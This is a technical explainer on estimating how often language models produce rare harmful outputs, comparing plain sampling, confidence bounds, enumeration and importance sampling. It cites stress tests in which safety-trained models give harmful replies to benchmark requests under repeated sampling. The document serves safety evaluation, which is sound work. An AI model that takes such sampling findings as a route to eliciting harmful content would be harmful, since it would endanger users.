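# Estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs: Monte Carlo sampling and kernel quadrature compared

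## What is being estimated?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the model takes the user's message as a prompt and builds a reply one small piece at a time, usually drawing each piece at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different replies. Nearly all of them may be harmless while a few, perhaps one in a million, contain something the developer has tried hard to train the model not to produce. Developers and outside testers want to know how probable such a reply is, and they have to estimate it from a limited number of trials.

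### The model as a probability distribution

The small pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, lists about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, 200,000 for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4.

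A completion is one full text that the model generates in reply to a prompt. Write c for the prompt and x for a completion made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary and to a special end symbol, which stops the text. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) × p(end | c, x₁, …, xₖ)

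Suppose the prompt asks whether it will rain, and the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, "today" a probability of 0.3 after "Not", and the end symbol a probability of 0.5 after "Not today". The completion "Not today" then has probability 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003. Without the end symbol, the product would be 0.006, which is the probability that a reply starts with "Not today". *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability of a complete string from the probability that a string begins in a certain way.

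The distribution p also depends on how the operator runs the model, so a harm rate measured at one setting may not hold at another. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so one completion has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

A 100-token reply is short, about eighty words of English, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length. A machine that had scored a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Real completions have no fixed length, so the full set of strings is infinite. Re and colleagues mention special cases where dynamic programming can still compute the sum exactly, because the model is simple enough to be a finite-state automaton or context-free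 grammar and the quantity splits into a sum of local parts. This method does not work for a modern language model paired with a judgement about the meaning of a whole text.

### The harm rate

Somebody or something has to decide which completions count as harmful. The judge, a classifier or a person, reads a completion x and returns a label h(x), which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. (The label may depend on the prompt as well, but with the prompt fixed there is no need to write it.) The harm rate for the prompt c is the probability that the judge labels a completion drawn from the model harmful:

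H(c) = Σ p(x | c) h(x), summed over all completions x

Since h(x) is either 0 or 1, the sum is the total probability of the harmful completions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability of a query.

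The definition of H(c) includes the judge. Angell and colleagues use a classifier that scores a completion at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the same model's harm rate on the same prompt would be equal or higher. H(c) is the rate at which the judge labels completions harmful. The judge's mistakes can make this differ from the rate of actual harm, but by how much is a separate question.

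Experiments by Angell and colleagues show why a single reply gives little information about H(c). They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained models, without trying to trick the models into answering. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 did so for 1.0%. The researchers then drew 10,000 completions per request at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful completion was 74.0% for Llama, 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4. For Llama and Qwen, most requests therefore had a small but nonzero harm rate, although some of the completions counted as harmful may be the judge's errors. These two models also had the same greedy result even though their sampling results differed by about 10 percentage points.

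If prompt c arrives with probability D(c) and has harm rate H(c), the overall rate is the average Σ D(c) H(c). An average of one in a million can mean that every prompt has a rate of 10⁻⁶, or that one prompt in a thousand has a rate of 10⁻³ and the others have a rate of zero. In the second case, a user who has found a bad prompt can keep sending it, with a one in a thousand chance of a harmful output each time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports averaged rates. The company had the new model regenerate the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. This average doesn't show which conversations carry the risk. From here on, "harm rate" means the rate for one prompt, H, unless stated otherwise.

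### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown number. The simplest one for H is the Monte Carlo estimate, which is the average of the judge's labels on n completions drawn independently from the model. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the method for electronic computers at Los Alamos in the 1940s, under a code name taken from the Monte Carlo casino. *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a Carnegie Mellon course handout, derives the estimate's basic properties in a few lines.

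Take a prompt with a harm rate of 0.01 and n = 10,000 completions. The tester, of course, does not know the 0.01.

- The **bias** of an estimator is its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, minus the true value. Each label has an average of H, so the average of n labels does too, and the Monte Carlo estimate has a bias of zero.
- The **variance** is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. For independent labels it is H(1 − H)/n, here 0.0099/10,000, or about one in a million.
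- The **standard error** is the square root of the variance, here about 0.001. A typical run will land within a tenth of a percentage point or so of the true 1%.
- The **relative error** is the standard error divided by the true rate, √((1 − H)/(nH)), here about 0.1, or 10%.
- A **confidence bound** is a number computed from the data by a rule that rarely errs on the wrong side. An upper bound at 95% confidence comes out at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that rate is.

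If the judge finds 108 harmful completions, the estimate is 0.0108. Substituting this for the unknown H in the formula gives a standard error of about 0.00103. With this many harmful completions, the estimate is roughly normally distributed, so the tester can add 1.645 standard errors and report an upper bound of about 0.0125 with approximately 95% confidence.

If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the sample is still 10,000 completions, the standard error falls to 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than before. But the relative error, which is the measure that matters for rare events, rises to 10, or 1,000%. In 99 runs out of 100, the judge will find no harmful completions and the estimate will be zero. In nearly all the others, it will find one and the estimate will be 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over all runs is exactly 10⁻⁶, but no single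 run gives an estimate close to the true rate.

Relative error is suitable only for unbiased estimators, because it does not measure bias. An estimator that always answers zero has zero variance and therefore zero relative error, but it is worthless because all of its error is bias. The average squared error of any estimator is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a method may lower the variance by raising the bias. Anyone who proposes a lower-variance estimator of a rare harm rate should therefore address its bias too.

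The variance of the Monte Carlo estimate depends only on H and n, so an output space of size 10⁵⁰⁰ does not by itself make random sampling harder. Ordinary numerical integration, by contrast, evaluates a function on a grid of points, and the work typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to the Carnegie Mellon handout. Random sampling becomes difficult when H is small, because estimating H with the same relative error then takes many more samples.

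### What one can compute exactly

Language models are an unusual case for these methods because they allow both exact sampling and exact calculation of probabilities. In many problems in statistics and physics, one can compute probabilities only up to an unknown constant and draw samples only approximately. Weather and climate models, an example in the Carnegie Mellon handout, can be simulated by running them forward, but there is little hope of writing down the probability of the result. With a language model, drawing one token after another from the next-token probabilities yields each completion x with exactly the probability p(x | c). Anyone with access to those probabilities can also compute how likely the model was to write any given text, whatever its source. Jones and colleagues note that this takes a single forward pass, that is, one run of the network over the text.

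Computing a completion's probability in one forward pass requires access to the model's token probabilities. Someone who sees only the text of replies can only sample. The completion must also include everything the model generated. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as producing a long internal chain of thought before they respond. For such a model, the probability of the visible answer alone is a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to it, so one forward pass cannot compute it.

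By contrast, we have no formula for the function h. We learn a completion's label by running the judge on it, and strictly speaking we learn nothing about any other completion from doing so.

A tester who has found some harmful completions, by whatever means, can add up their exact probabilities. The total is guaranteed to be a lower bound on H, but it is nearly always too small to be useful, because there are far too many harmful completions to find. If each token in a completion of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the completion has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and it would take more than 10²⁴ such completions to make up a harm rate of 10⁻⁶. Jones and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they use the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for the risk of a query. This probability is easy to compute, but they warn that it may not reflect how likely the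 model is to give useful instructions in some form.

### Why small rates matter

OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If the harm rate, averaged over all those messages, were 10⁻⁶, the expected number of harmful completions would be 2.5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 2,500 a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) make the same point with the same traffic figure in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and even the lowest of these would mean two or three cases a day. The traffic figure is probably now too low, since OpenAI counted more than half a billion users when it published the figure, and CTV News reported in July 2026 that the company had passed one billion.

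The expected number of cases differs from the probability of at least one. With a million queries a day and a rate of 10⁻⁶ on each, the expected number is 1, while the probability of at least one case is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues equates the two, an approximation that works only while the expected number is well below 1. A developer may care about the expected number for a lesser harm, but the probability of at least one matters more when a single case would be a catastrophe.

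Tests before release use far fewer queries. Jones and colleagues describe typical evaluation sets as holding hundreds to thousands. If the rate of harmful completions is 10⁻⁶, a test of a thousand completions has about one chance in a thousand of containing any, so a clean result is likely even if the model will produce thousands of harmful completions a day after release.

There are two broad strategies for doing better. The first, random sampling, draws completions from the model, or from a different distribution with weights that correct for the difference, and averages their labels. It does not assume that harmful completions resemble one another, but its error is large unless enough of the draws are harmful. The second, kernel quadrature, computes a weighted sum of the labels at chosen completions. The weights come from a kernel, a function that gives the assumed similarity of any two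 texts. If similar completions have similar labels, each label carries information about texts that the judge has never read. The method's promised accuracy depends on this assumption.

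## What can plain sampling establish, and can any method do better without assumptions?

The variance of the Monte Carlo estimate is H(1 − H)/n. The label on one random completion is 1 with probability H and 0 otherwise, so its average is H. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the squared label equals the label, and its average is also H. The variance of the label is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or H − H² = H(1 − H). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n labels has variance nH(1 − H). The estimate is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and gives H(1 − H)/n. When H is small, 1 − H is close to 1, and the relative error is about 1/√(nH).

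A tester should expect to find nH harmful completions in the sample, and when H is small, the relative error depends only on this number. The error is about 50% when the expected number is 4 and about 10% when it is 100. A relative error of 10% therefore requires roughly 100/H completions, which is a million at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and a hundred million at a rate of 10⁻⁶. Long replies take longer to generate and judge, but the tester doesn't need more of them, because the required number doesn't depend on the size of the output space.

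Liu and colleagues used plain sampling to get a reference value for checking faster methods. In a task about toxic stories, they drew 1,048,576 completions and estimated a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 13 hits. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√13, or 28%, so if a faster method gives an answer a quarter higher or lower, the comparison can't show which is closer to the truth.

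The standard error describes typical runs. Some testers will want a promise about the single run they can afford, for example that the estimate has a 95% chance of landing within 10% of the true rate. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) quotes a sufficient sample size from Dagum and Luby. To be within a fraction η of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

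n ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (H η²)

At H = 10⁻⁶, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.5 billion completions. A later refinement by Cheng reduces it to about 760 million. Both formulas are inversely proportional to H, like the cruder estimate of 100/H, so a tighter formula reduces only the constant factor. Both also require a value for H, which the tester doesn't know, so in practice the tester has to use the smallest rate they care about.

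### When the judge finds nothing harmful

Since H is unknown, testers usually substitute the estimate for it in the variance formula. This "plug-in" variance works well with a hundred harmful completions. With none, the estimate is 0 and the plug-in variance is 0 × 1/n = 0, so the tester would report a harm rate of zero with no uncertainty, whether they had sampled ten completions or ten million.

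If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no harmful ones in 99% of runs. The supposed 95% confidence interval then shrinks to the single point zero, so it contains the true rate in only about 1% of runs.

A clean sample does carry information, because a high rate would have made it unlikely. If the rate is H, then n independent completions are all harmless with probability (1 − H)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for H gives the largest rate under which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance:

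H = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If n sampled completions contain no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean completions and 0.03% after 10,000. Lowering it to 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra completions, since the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

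As with any confidence bound, the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which would require a prior over the rate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply this kind of bound to a model's harm rate on a single prompt. They reserve half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, so their formula for a clean sample is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. With about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, they never saw a harmful reply. Even so, the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. A bound of 26% appears repeatedly in their results, and the formula gives that value for a dozen clean completions.

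### Exact bounds for any count

The rule of three is a special case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the judge labels k of n completions harmful, the upper bound is the rate at which a count of k or fewer has a 5% probability. For k = 0, this gives the earlier equation (1 − H)ⁿ = 0.05. The lower bound is defined the same way, but with counts of k or more. For a two-sided 95% interval, each bound uses 2.5% instead of 5%.

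The upper bound falls below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that, under the true rate, a count that low or lower has a probability of less than 5%. Together, such low counts occur in less than 5% of samples, so the bound is at or above the true rate in more than 95% of them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states this property for every true rate and every sample size, without a normal approximation. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error probability is often well under 5%, and the interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be. Several popular approximations give shorter intervals, but these can miss the true rate more often than they should.

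For 10 harmful completions in 10,000, the estimate is 10⁻³ and the exact 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.84 × 10⁻³, so the true rate could plausibly be half the estimate or nearly twice it. (A footnote in Angell and colleagues has the same example but gives the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower end. The exponent should be −3.) The plug-in formula gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.62 × 10⁻³, which is too low at both ends but no longer absurd. For the 13 hits of Liu and colleagues, the exact interval is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, with the upper end about three times the lower.

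*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the upper bound to a related problem, the probability that a sampled answer leaks information that developers have tried to remove from a model. It also covers answers scored by the fraction of the information they leak. In that case it bounds the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, and the bound holds for all thresholds at once.

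The formula assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plot the interval as the sample grows, and its ends jump whenever another harmful reply appears. Someone who watches such a plot and stops when the interval looks favorable no longer has 95% confidence. Testing many prompts also weakens the guarantee, because 5% of the bounds may fail. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* addresses this problem when selecting among candidate prompts for an automated judge. It fixes the candidates before using the data for the bound, then splits the permitted error probability among them. For a clean sample on each of 313 prompts, splitting 5% in this way replaces 3/n with ln(313/0.05)/n, or about 8.7/n. All 313 bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, but each is about three times as loose.

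### Ten thousand replies to the same request

In their repeated-sampling experiment, Angell and colleagues used plain sampling on a large scale, drawing 10,000 completions from each of five models for each of 313 harmful requests, nearly 16 million in total. The table shows the share of requests for which each model gave at least one reply that the judge labelled harmful.

| Model | In one greedy reply | In 10,000 sampled replies |
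|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share grew sixfold for the smallest Llama model and sixtyfold for Olmo. Which model looks safer can also depend on the number of samples. With few samples per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen did, but the order reversed at around 1,000 samples.

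The right-hand column counts requests whose harm rate is above roughly 10⁻⁴, though the cutoff is not sharp. A request with a rate of 10⁻³ is almost certain to produce a harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, one with a rate of 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁵ has a chance of just under 10%. For the 82.1% of requests on which Olmo gave only harmless replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for each request taken alone, or 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ if all the bounds must hold at once. A rate at either bound would produce thousands of harmful replies if ten million users sent the same request.

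The column is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63% of requests even for a model that never produced a harmful reply. Olmo's result limits how high the false-alarm rate can be on its replies. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about 2 × 10⁻⁵ would by itself have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests observed for Olmo. The judge may be less accurate on another model's replies, so this doesn't settle how much of Llama's 74.0% is real. Reading a sample of the flagged replies would help answer that question.

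Ten thousand samples are enough to tell whether a harm rate is well above 10⁻⁴. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% would take a million samples per request, or 313 million for each model.

### A limit that applies to every method

A tester with access to the model can compute the exact probability of any completion and choose which completions to judge. Plain sampling uses neither ability. However, without an assumption about which completions are harmful, no method can use them to certify low rates with far fewer judgements than plain sampling needs.

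Suppose the tester has unlimited computing power and knows p(x | c) for every completion x, so the only constraint is how many completions the judge can label. The tester may pick completions at random or by a rule, and may use earlier labels to decide what to judge next. If the judge labels all n completions harmless, the tester will certify that the harm rate is below ε. The probability of issuing a wrong certificate should be at most δ.

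Now let someone choose the set of harmful completions by tossing a biased coin once for each completion, with a probability ε of "harmful", and keep the results hidden. Whatever the tester has seen so far, the next unjudged completion is harmful with probability ε. Its probability under the model makes no difference, and neither does the rule by which the tester picked it. The n labels are therefore all harmless with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. (Judging the same completion twice only wastes a judgement.)

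Meanwhile, the true harm rate is almost exactly ε. The harm rate is Σ p(x | c) h(x), and each h(x) is now a coin toss, so over the tosses the harm rate has mean ε and variance ε(1 − ε) Σ p(x | c)². The sum of squares cannot exceed the probability of the most likely completion. If no completion has a probability above 10⁻²⁰, and ε is 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation of the harm rate is at most 10⁻¹³, or one ten-millionth of ε.

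So with a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ, apart from a negligible correction, the tester sees nothing but harmless labels while the harm rate is ε, and certifies that it is lower. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε

With fewer judgements, the chance of a wrong certificate exceeds δ on average over the coin tosses, and hence for at least one particular set of harmful completions. A guarantee that covers every possible set is then out of reach. (The tiny spread of the harm rate around ε means that, strictly, the argument rules out certifying a rate a hair below ε.)

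For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the limit is about three million judgements, the same number that the rule of three gives, so no method can do better than plain sampling at this task. By the same argument, estimating the rate takes almost as many judgements as certifying it, because an estimate that is reliably within a factor of two of the truth could also be used to distinguish a rate of ε from a rate of zero.

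Unlike texts labelled harmful by coin toss, real harmful completions resemble one another, often share words and tend to begin in similar ways. The limit therefore doesn't imply that any real harm rate is hard to estimate. It implies that a method needing far fewer judgements must get its advantage from some such regularity, and that its guarantee is only as good as the tester's reasons for believing in the regularity. This also applies to importance sampling. In the coin-toss case, nobody could design a proposal that produces harmful completions more often, because no feature of the texts would predict which ones are harmful.

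The argument also treats the judge as a black box that returns one label at a time. A tester who can inspect the judge may do better. Several of the judges in Nazeri and colleagues search for words on a list, so anyone who has the list knows a lot about which completions are harmful before judging any. Having the weights of a large neural network judge helps much less, because there is no practical way to tell from them which texts it would flag.

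### When a few completions carry much of the probability

The calculation assumes that probability is spread thinly over many completions. This is usually a safe assumption for long replies at temperature 1. But a safety-trained model may answer a harmful request with one of a few stock refusals, which are short and can be very probable. Low temperatures concentrate the probability further. At the extreme, greedy decoding always produces the same completion, so judging it once gives the exact harm rate.

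When a model concentrates its probability on a few completions, a different kind of bound is possible. Suppose the tester has judged a set of distinct completions, found all of them harmless, and added up their exact probabilities to a total of S. The harm rate is then at most 1 − S, because that is the total probability of everything else the model could write. This enumeration bound holds with certainty, provided the judge always gives the same label to the same text.

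Enumeration and sampling can also be combined. Suppose twenty stock refusals make up 90% of the probability. If all twenty are judged harmless, the harm rate H is at most 0.1. If R is the harm rate among the remaining completions, then H = 0.1 × R, so showing that R is below 10⁻⁵ is enough to show that H is below 10⁻⁶. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 clean judgements instead of three million. If the enumerated completions have total probability S, sampling only the remainder multiplies the number of judgements needed by 1 − S. The minimum number that any method needs shrinks by the same factor, which can be shown by tossing the coins only for the remaining completions, with a probability of ε/(1 − S) each. If the remainder is thinly spread, the combined method is therefore again as good as possible.

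The simplest way to sample the remainder is to draw from the model as usual and skip the judge whenever a completion has come up before. This saves judgements, but the tester still has to generate three million replies. A tester with access to token probabilities can avoid generating that many by storing the enumerated completions in a tree, subtracting their probability from each branch and rescaling what is left. Every draw from the adjusted tree is then outside the enumerated set.

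Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, turned enumeration into a practical algorithm. It starts from the empty reply and keeps a list of unfinished beginnings. At each step it takes the most probable beginning, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all its continuations, and passes any finished replies to the judge. The total probability of the replies judged harmful so far is a lower bound on the harm rate, and 1 minus the total probability of those judged harmless is an upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs to resolve every sequence above a given probability. Any method must expand every unfinished beginning above that threshold, and because a text is never more probable than its beginning, working from the most probable downwards expands nothing else.

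The tests covered replies of at most 32 tokens, with up to 2,500 model runs per prompt. In a toxicity task with adversarial instructions, the algorithm left an average of 21.5% to 39% of the probability unresolved across 300 prompts, depending on the model. It proved an average of 68.4% of the probability harmless and 9.2% harmful for Qwen3-4B, compared with 3.1% harmless and 68.3% harmful for Gemma-3-12B.

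Harmless replies are harder to account for than harmful ones because the toxicity judge counts a reply as harmful if any beginning of it is toxic. Once a beginning is toxic, every text that continues it is labeled harmful, but the algorithm has to follow a harmless beginning to the end because the next word may be toxic. Upper bounds on a harm rate depend on the harmless replies. To certify a rate below 10⁻⁶ by enumeration alone, S would have to reach 99.9999%, and the best average in the toxicity task was 68.4%. Wadhwa and colleagues note that the method needs more computation when replies are longer or the model's probabilities are more spread out. It also needs the next-token probabilities, so it cannot be used on models available only through an interface that returns text.

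Lower bounds benefit from the same asymmetry. Adding up the probabilities of individual harmful completions gives a total too small to be useful, but Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful, which lets them count the whole branch. They search the tree for promising branches using the model's internal activations. A poor search weakens the bound but cannot make it false, because the sum over any part of the tree is at most the sum over the whole. With the same budget of about 1,000 tokens at which sampling found nothing, their lower bounds ranged from zero to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A developer can then be certain that some prompts have a nonzero harm rate, but with a lower bound of one in a million and an upper bound of 10%, still knows very little about how large that rate is.

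### Related theorems, and what an assumption can buy

Both the enumeration bound and the 1/√n error of random sampling have counterparts in information-based complexity, which studies how accurately something can be computed from a limited number of function values. Heinrich and Novak, in *Optimal Summation and Integration by Deterministic, Randomized, and Quantum Algorithms*, consider algorithms that estimate the average of N numbers between −1 and 1 after reading only n of them. The best deterministic algorithm has a worst-case error of exactly (N − n)/N, since the unread numbers could all be 1 or all be −1. If all completions were equally probable, S would be n/N, and this error would equal the enumeration bound 1 − S.

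Randomised algorithms can do much better than deterministic ones. Peter Mathé found the smallest worst-case error a randomised algorithm can achieve, which is close to 1/(1 + √n) for large N. With N = 10⁵⁰⁰ and n = 10,000, the best randomised algorithm has an error of about 0.0099, while the best deterministic one is practically useless, with an error indistinguishable from 1. The plain average comes within about 1% of the randomised optimum. Mathé's algorithm improves on it by dividing the sum by slightly more than n, which adds a small bias towards zero but lowers the variance.

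These results concern absolute error over all bounded functions, so they are uninformative about rare events. If the harm rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 10⁻⁶, far below 1/√n for any practical n. The coin-toss argument does address rare events, using a technique that Nikolai Bakhvalov introduced in 1959 and that computer scientists know as Yao's principle. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains why something like it is necessary. Two functions that agree at every point a deterministic algorithm reads and differ elsewhere are enough to defeat that algorithm, but no single pair defeats an algorithm that picks its points at random. One therefore draws the function itself at random and calculates the average error of the best deterministic algorithm. No randomised algorithm can have a smaller worst-case error than this. According to Novak (2014), in *Some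 Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, all known lower bounds for randomised integration use this technique.

The expression ln(1/δ)/ε also appears in learning theory. Ehrenfeucht et al. prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that learning a rule to within an error of ε, with a failure probability of δ, requires at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε random labelled examples, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class of rules. In safety engineering, Butler and Finelli similarly found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that quantifying the reliability of such software with standard statistical methods would require an impractically large amount of testing.

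Eisenberg and Rivest found in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples* that, for a broad family of classes, choosing the examples doesn't help much, because the learner still needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε random examples when the distribution is unknown. But for one class, if the distribution is known to be smooth, choosing examples cuts the number to the order of ln(1/ε). To see how this can happen, suppose all completions could be arranged on a line so that everything beyond an unknown point was harmful. That assumption alone would let a tester find the point by repeated halving, and about twenty judgements would locate it to within a millionth of the line.

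A weaker and more common assumption is smoothness, meaning that the function changes only gradually from one point to the next. Bakhvalov worked out how much smoothness reduces the error for functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order k are bounded. Novak reports that, with n evaluations, the best deterministic error is proportional to n^(−k/d) and the best randomised error to n^(−k/d − 1/2). A method can achieve the randomised rate by using half of the evaluations to build a smooth approximation, integrating that approximation exactly, and using random sampling only to estimate the integral of the difference between the true function and the approximation.

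With two variables and k = 2, smoothness contributes a factor of 1/n on top of the 1/√n from random sampling. With 1,000 variables it contributes only n^(−0.002), which is 0.97 at a million evaluations. The constants also depend on k and d, so these figures are only a guide, but Novak gives one case with exact constants. For functions of d variables that change by no more than the largest change in any coordinate, the best deterministic error is d/(2d + 2) × n^(−1/d) when n is the d-th power of a whole number. With 100 variables, getting this error below 0.1 takes 5¹⁰⁰ evaluations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Such a function varies by at most 1 over the whole cube, so plain random sampling achieves a standard error of at most 0.1 with 25 evaluations. Kernel quadrature relies on an assumption of this general type, and numerical representations of text commonly have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.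 It can therefore beat random sampling on completions only if the labels are far more regular than a bound on how fast they change would guarantee.

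## How does importance sampling reach rarer outputs, and when is its stated error wrong?

Importance sampling draws completions from a second distribution, the proposal, which produces harmful ones more often than the model does. It then weights the judge's labels to correct for the difference. Physicists used it for nuclear shielding problems as early as 1950, according to *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995). No method can do much better than plain sampling without an assumption about which completions are harmful, so the tester has to build that assumption into the proposal.

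Write q(x | c) for the probability of a completion under the proposal. Its importance weight is w(x) = p(x | c)/q(x | c), so a harmful completion that is a thousand times as probable under the proposal as under the model counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate from n independent draws is

Ĥ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

The average of w(x)h(x) over the proposal is the harm rate, because q cancels:

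Σ q(x | c) × [p(x | c)/q(x | c)] × h(x) = Σ p(x | c) h(x) = H

The cancellation works only where q is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every harmful completion that the model can. A tester can easily break this support condition by accident. Many systems, for instance, discard the least probable tokens at each step. If the proposal does this and the model doesn't, some harmful completions become impossible to draw, and the estimate is too low on average however many samples the tester takes.

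When the probabilities are available only up to a constant, unlike those of a language model, statisticians divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a lower limit on the variance of that version, which for a rare event means a relative error of at least about 2/√n, or 6% with 1,000 samples. The estimator above has no such floor. Its variance is

Var(Ĥ) = (1/n) × [Σ p(x | c)² h(x)/q(x | c) − H²]

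This is zero if q(x | c) = p(x | c)h(x)/H, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on harm. Every draw is then harmful and has weight H, so a single completion gives H exactly. A tester can't use this proposal directly, because computing it requires knowing H and every label. They could sample from it by drawing from the model until the judge labels a completion harmful, but that takes 1/H draws on average, and importance sampling is meant to avoid drawing that many.

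For any other proposal, the error depends on two numbers. Let Q be the probability that the proposal produces a harmful completion. Let M be the average, over the proposal's harmful completions, of the squared ratio p(x | harmful)/q(x | harmful). Then the squared relative error is

(M/Q − 1)/n

M is 1 if the proposal produces different harmful completions in the same proportions to one another as the model does, and larger otherwise. With Q = 0.5 and M = 1, a hundred samples give a relative error of 10%, whether the harm rate is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹². But changing the proposal to raise Q can raise M by much more. For this reason, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that hitting the rare event more often does not by itself give a better estimate than plain sampling.

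### Weights multiply over tokens

A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is also a product, with each token contributing the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the proposal. Two models that differ only slightly at each token can therefore assign vastly different probabilities to a whole completion.

Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical token is about 20% more or less probable under one model than under the other. The average weight under the proposal is always 1, because the model's probabilities add up to 1, but the average squared weight over T tokens is e^(0.04T). This is about 3,000 for a reply of 200 tokens and about 5.5 × 10³⁴ for 2,000 tokens. If the two models differ only in the first 20 tokens, it is about 2.2.

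At 200 tokens, the median weight is 0.02. Half of the total weight comes from completions with weights above 55, but only about one draw in 430 has a weight that large, so a sample of 100 will usually contain none.

These figures can serve as illustrative values of M, although only the ratios on harmful completions affect the estimate and real ratios are not independent. If half of the proposal's completions are harmful and M is 3,000, importance sampling needs about 600,000 samples for a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs as many at a harm rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so importance sampling would be the worse method for any prompt with a higher rate. With M = 2.2, importance sampling needs only about 350 samples.

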